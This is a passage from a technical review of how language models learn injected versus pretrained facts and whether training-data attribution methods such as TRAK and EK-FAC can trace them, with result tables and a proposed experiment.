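Yu and colleagues tested the changes on real facts in FTRACE-TREx. They used each method to select 11,522 training examples, the same number as the labelled supports for the 50 test facts, then deleted those examples and retrained. The table shows how far accuracy on the 50 facts fell, in percentage points, compared with models retrained on the full data. The last column shows the fall for other newly learned facts that share a relation with one of the 50, for the rightmost version of each method that has a result.

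| Examples deleted | Original score | Log-odds | Log-odds, top ten tokens | Fall for related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choices | 8 | 40 | not available | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC's choices | 30 | 44 | 46 | 13.9 |
| Grad-Dot's choices | 7 | 22 | 23 | 7.7 |
| BM25's choices | 15 | – | – | 2.4 |
| All labelled supports | 9 | – | – | 1.1 |

Log-odds gradients made all three methods better at finding examples that affect the answers. This is stronger evidence for using them than the CATT scores, because it doesn't depend on an answer key. Choosing the top ten tokens added only one or two points, probably because the model predicts only a short hidden name in each FTRACE example, so there are few irrelevant predictions to average in.

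TRAK's original score did much worse here than in the test by Park and colleagues, where deleting the examples it selected lowered accuracy by 34%. They averaged over ten models, let the number of deleted examples vary between methods, and had no retrained control.

Some of the deleted examples seem to have taught the model general patterns for a relation, because accuracy on related facts fell too. Subtracting that fall as a rough correction leaves an effect on the 50 facts of about 32 points for EK-FAC, 28 for TRAK, 15 for Grad-Dot, 13 for BM25 and 8 for the labelled supports. Grad-Dot's advantage over BM25 then almost disappears, but EK-FAC and TRAK stay well ahead. When TRAK used log-odds, its deletions included on average only 24% of a fact's labelled supports, compared with 76% for BM25's.

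## Do injected facts behave like facts learned in ordinary pretraining?

Yu and colleagues found that log-odds gradients helped on both invented and real facts. Averaging only the top tokens helped a lot on CATT but barely on FTRACE. Results for injected facts can therefore carry over to real ones, but whether they do depends partly on how differently models learn the two kinds of fact.

A typical fact appears at scattered points in pretraining, among billions of unrelated sentences, in different wordings and alongside related facts. Injected facts usually come in a short burst at the end of training. Li and colleagues, for example, took finished chat models, trained them for three passes over the FakeWiki texts and then asked them the questions.

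Several groups have planted text in training data to study how models learn it. They didn't run attribution methods on the resulting models, so any conclusions about attribution scores are inferences from their results.

### Gain and forgetting after each exposure

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining partly trained versions of the open model OLMo on its original data. Every 100 steps, they replaced a small part of the batch with passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. GPT-4 wrote the 120 passages, of which 40 appeared ten times in identical form, 40 appeared ten times in varying paraphrases, and 40 appeared only once. Ordinary pretraining then continued for another 1,500 steps.

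Each passage came with 15 unfinished sentences. Five were taken word for word from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine facts from different parts of the passage. Chang, Park and colleagues tracked the log probability of the right ending at every step. This log probability jumped after each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text. The jumps were larger in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion, but they did not grow as pretraining went on.

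The forgetting followed a simple pattern. Let R(t) be the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the peak that follows the last exposure. Their fitted line amounts to:

R(t) ≈ a · log₁₀(τ/t)

Here a is the share of the gain lost with each tenfold increase in t, and τ is the value of t at which none of the gain remains. For word-for-word sentences from the identical passages, a was 0.25 in the larger model when it had already trained on 500 billion tokens, and the estimate of τ was about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. On this line, 60% of the gain remains after 100 steps and 35% after 1,000. The estimate of τ is an extrapolation, because the experiment followed the models for less than 7 billion tokens after the last exposure.

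The table gives a for the larger model at two stages of its pretraining:

| Test sentence | Identical passages, 500 billion tokens | Paraphrases, 500 billion tokens | Identical passages, 1.5 trillion tokens | Paraphrases, 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrased | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Combining facts | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

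Paraphrasing usually slowed forgetting, but it had no consistent advantage in a run with smaller batches and a constant learning rate. The two groups also contained different passages, which could explain part of a small difference between them.

Batch size itself mattered more. When Chang, Park and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure produced a larger gain, but the estimate of τ for the identical passages fell from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. A fact that recurs less than once every τ tokens would never build up in the model. The researchers measured changes in probability and did not test whether any of the models could write the right answers unaided.

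This suggests that when the model saw a text during training matters for attribution. Suppose 40 pretraining documents state that Carleton College is in the USA. The effect of the early ones may have faded almost completely by the end of training, but an answer key marks all 40 alike. Injected documents are all recent, so treating them alike is fairer, and their effect on the model has had little time to fade. That should raise attribution scores, though saturation tends to lower them for methods that use ordinary gradients.

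### Timing and dilution in a full pretraining run

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted text from the start of pretraining. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each model, they trained a second one on the same data plus planted book passages, test questions and biographies of made-up people. They randomly assigned each planted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they removed 7,540 web documents that matched a planted text.

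The planted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus in total and 0.016% of the larger one. With the same number of copies, the models trained on the larger corpus memorised nearly every kind of planted text less well.

Timing also had a strong effect. In some of the smaller models, Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted the texts during only one quarter of training. Texts planted in the first quarter left no measurable memory in the finished model, while texts planted in the last quarter left more than the same texts spread over the whole run. Fact-tracing benchmarks therefore inject facts when they are likely to leave the strongest trace, at the end of training.

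A related test shows how faint the trace of a pretraining document can be. The task is to judge whether a biography was in the training data, using only the model's loss on it. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the largest model trained on the larger corpus:

| Copies of the biography | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.00 |

By this measure, a biography that the model saw once is almost indistinguishable from one it never saw. An attribution method might still detect a difference, because a gradient contains more information than a loss, but the signal would be weak. In CATT, by comparison, a model trained on each document 200 times when each fact had only one document.

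The share of unrelated text also affects what a model learns. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mixed 5% fictional documents with 95% web text because, with 50% or 100% fiction, the models seemed to memorise the documents word for word without ever getting better at predicting related ones. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues mention mixing ordinary text into their training data. Without it, each document probably leaves a stronger trace, and there are fewer distractors to rank. Both should make the source easier to find, except where memorisation leads to saturation.

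### Does the wording have to vary?

Repeating a text many times does not guarantee that a model can use the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 made-up people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a small model from scratch on the biographies alone, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and then tested whether it could answer the same kinds of questions about the other half.

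| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order of facts | 41% |
| Five, with the same wording but different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and orders | 96.6% |

With a single biography, the model could recite the text almost perfectly. It did moderately well only on birth dates (33%), which always came right after the name.

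To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier could not predict the employer until the word just before the employer appeared. The model had apparently learned that whoever was born on a certain date and went to a certain university works at a certain company. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier could predict nearly every fact from the person's name.

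If this also happens with injected facts, identical copies could produce a model that has memorised the source but can't answer the question. A benchmark that keeps only facts the model answers correctly would drop these. For the facts that remain, gradient-based methods should match varied documents to a short question more easily, because the model has tied the answer to the name and not to a particular sequence of sentences. But on CATT, more documents per fact lowered recall for TRAK and EK-FAC.

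Models that already know a lot may need less variety. In CATT, a model trained on one document per function answered 89% of the questions correctly, although one document per rule was not enough. The Hubble results on paraphrasing are also mixed. At high repetition, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased biographies recalled details from a name alone better than one trained on exact copies. But models trained on paraphrases of multiple-choice test questions failed to answer the originals.

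Stating a fact plainly isn't necessarily the best way to teach it to a model either. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained some models on structured lists of the people, places and events in their fictional stories. These models nearly memorised the lists but improved less on the questions than models trained on news stories, blog posts and other documents. There were far fewer lists than documents, so training repeated each list more often, which may explain part of the difference. FTRACE-Synth's pairs of short statements are closer to the lists, though their names and wording vary.

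### Learning new facts in fine-tuning

Models learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on questions made from Wikidata triples. They classed a fact as unknown if the original model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts. They varied the share of unknown facts in the training set and updated all of the model's parameters.

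The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after five to ten passes over the data, they had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes they had learned all the facts, but accuracy on held-out questions had dropped. On held-out questions that the original model had answered reliably, a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, while a model fine-tuned only on well-known facts stayed at about 98%.

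Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, saw similar damage in small models trained on made-up biographies. When they fine-tuned a model on new people, it lost the ability to recall many facts about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. The model's attention patterns, which control how it combines information from different words, barely changed, and a tiny network without attention showed the same forgetting. Zucchet and colleagues therefore think that new facts overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers, where models store much of their factual knowledge.

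Injection can change a model in ways unrelated to the queried fact. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports earlier research which found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. If that happens in a fact-tracing benchmark, any text containing the right answer may have some real influence, including texts marked as wrong in the answer key. Methods that detect influence accurately would then receive lower scores.

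Training with LoRA, as in CATT, is another difference from ordinary pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues cite a finding by Biderman and colleagues that LoRA preserves a model's other abilities better than full fine-tuning but teaches the target material less well. LoRA does not always prevent damage, since CATT's models still lost a large part of their general knowledge.

LoRA could improve or worsen attribution scores. It confines most of the learning to a small set of parameters, so gradient-based methods have fewer numbers to compare or compress, but they miss whatever the model stores elsewhere. We would need to train on the same documents with and without LoRA to find out which effect is larger.

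### Invented facts have few connections

Gekhman and colleagues decided against using fake facts because they might behave differently from real ones. They saw a problem with each of the two usual ways to make them:

- **An invented subject with an invented answer.** Most new facts that a model meets are about someone or something it already knows a little about. An invented subject is a special case.
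- **A real subject with a false answer.** Teaching a model that Barack Obama was born in London does not add a fact if the model already knows that he was born in Honolulu. It replaces one.

FakeWiki, FTRACE-Synth and the function task in CATT use invented subjects. DATE-LM uses real subjects, such as Italian cheese, with false answers, so training has to overwrite any correct answers the model may have already learned.

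Real facts are also connected, so a model can use one to recall another. Allen-Zhu and Li built one such link into their data by making a person's place of work depend on the employer, so everyone at Meta worked in Menlo Park. In one version, each person had five biographies that always used the full name and kept the facts in the same order. The classifier could predict the employer from the person's name alone 98% of the time, but the place of work only 59% of the time. The model seemed to have learned where the company was, and to need the company's name before it could recall where the person worked.

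If a model learns where a Meta employee works partly from biographies of other Meta employees, an answer key based on people's names would count those biographies as wrong. Injected facts avoid this problem because their creators usually choose the answers at random. Attribution scores should therefore be higher for isolated facts like these than for facts connected to others, even if the attribution method works equally well on both.

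Texts about other subjects can also teach a model *how* to recall facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models first learned which answers were common, then stopped improving for a while before they began to learn facts about individuals. This plateau lasted longer when the data included more people. During the plateau, the models were learning to attend to the person's name. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

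Similarly, when Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some of the people several varied biographies, accuracy also rose for the others, who had just one each. In pretraining from scratch, a model's answer about one person depends partly on texts about many others. A model that has finished pretraining already has the general skill, so injecting a fact into it makes it easier to isolate the effect of the documents that state that fact.

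Names also make a difference, because a real name can suggest a nationality or a language, as Alemayehu Shumye does, and a model can guess from it. Zucchet and colleagues' models began giving confident wrong answers about people they had never seen as soon as they had learned facts about others. CATT's new tokens have no prior associations, so a model can't guess from them in this way, but they also make the injected facts easy to find by word search. Ordinary invented names, like those in FakeWiki, fall in between. We should expect the highest scores for new tokens and the lowest for common names, but none of these experiments changed only the names.

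### The same methods on both kinds of fact

In FTRACE, DATE-LM and the tests by Yu and colleagues, BM25's ranking relative to gradient-based methods differed between real facts and injected or altered ones. None of these comparisons shows that injection caused the difference, because the wording, the number of supports or the type of score also changed.

The benefit of log-odds gradients carried over to real facts, but Yu and colleagues had also fine-tuned their real-fact models shortly before the test. We don't know whether log-odds gradients would help with facts that a model learned early in pretraining.

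### How much can we learn from injected facts?

The main argument for injection is that we can know which texts taught the fact, at least as a group. Injection also allows a proper control. Hubble left some randomly chosen biographies out of the training data, so any difference between them and the others must come from the injection or from chance. Such a design can show how repetition, timing or wording affects a tracing method, which is very hard to establish from ordinary web text.

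It is reasonable to expect a method that fails on injected facts to fail on facts learned in pretraining too, but injected facts are not easier to trace in every respect. A method that can't find the only document about an invented function seems unlikely to find one sentence about Carleton College among millions of web pages. However, TRAK failed on CATT's look-alikes largely because the models had nearly memorised the real documents. A model that has seen a web page once or twice has usually not memorised it, so TRAK might not fail there for that reason.

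The case against relying on injected facts is that they are recent, isolated and unusually uniform. Every fact in a CATT model has the same number of documents, whereas real facts may be mentioned once or many thousands of times. Zucchet and colleagues found that when some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model was slower to learn about the rare people. A benchmark with the same number of documents for every fact can't show whether a method works for common facts but fails for rare ones. Injected facts also aren't always as isolated as intended, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues' model improved even on fictional events it had not read about.

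On balance, injected facts are a sound way to compare versions of a method and to find out why one fails. Results on them are much weaker evidence of how often a method would find the right source in a large pretraining corpus. Most of the differences described here should make finding the source harder in such a corpus, and the experiments on learning give no way to convert a score on injected facts into a score on pretraining data.

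### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could separate the effect of injection from other effects by planting real and invented facts in the same way. The real facts would have to be newer than the training data, such as a well-known politician's new job. Wei, Godbole and colleagues already plant Wikipedia passages about recent events. Facts like these have a known source but are also linked to things in the model's original training data.

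Each real fact would get an invented twin, made by replacing the names in its documents and leaving the rest of the wording alone. The experiment would then vary one condition at a time:

1. **Timing.** Plant the documents early in pretraining, late in pretraining, or in fine-tuning after it.
2. **Repetition.** Use 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents per fact, either as exact copies or as paraphrases.
3. **Training method.** In the fine-tuning condition, compare LoRA with full training.

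Researchers would check which facts each model had learned, then run the same attribution methods on the same large pool of texts. They would also delete each method's top-ranked texts and retrain the models, with random deletions and repeated runs as controls.

If the methods ranked in the same order for real facts and their invented twins in every condition, comparisons on invented facts would be trustworthy, even if the scores differed. If the order differed between real facts and their twins, the links and names would be responsible, because everything else would be the same. If the order differed only between early pretraining and fine-tuning, the timing would be responsible, and benchmark builders could keep their invented facts but inject them earlier.

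A small version would be feasible, since Chang, Park and colleagues needed about three days on eight graphics processors to continue pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model for 2,500 steps. A run of that length is enough to compare facts injected a few steps before the end with facts injected 2,000 steps before it. Testing facts from the first quarter of pretraining would require a full run like those in Hubble, a project that used 200,000 processor-hours in total.
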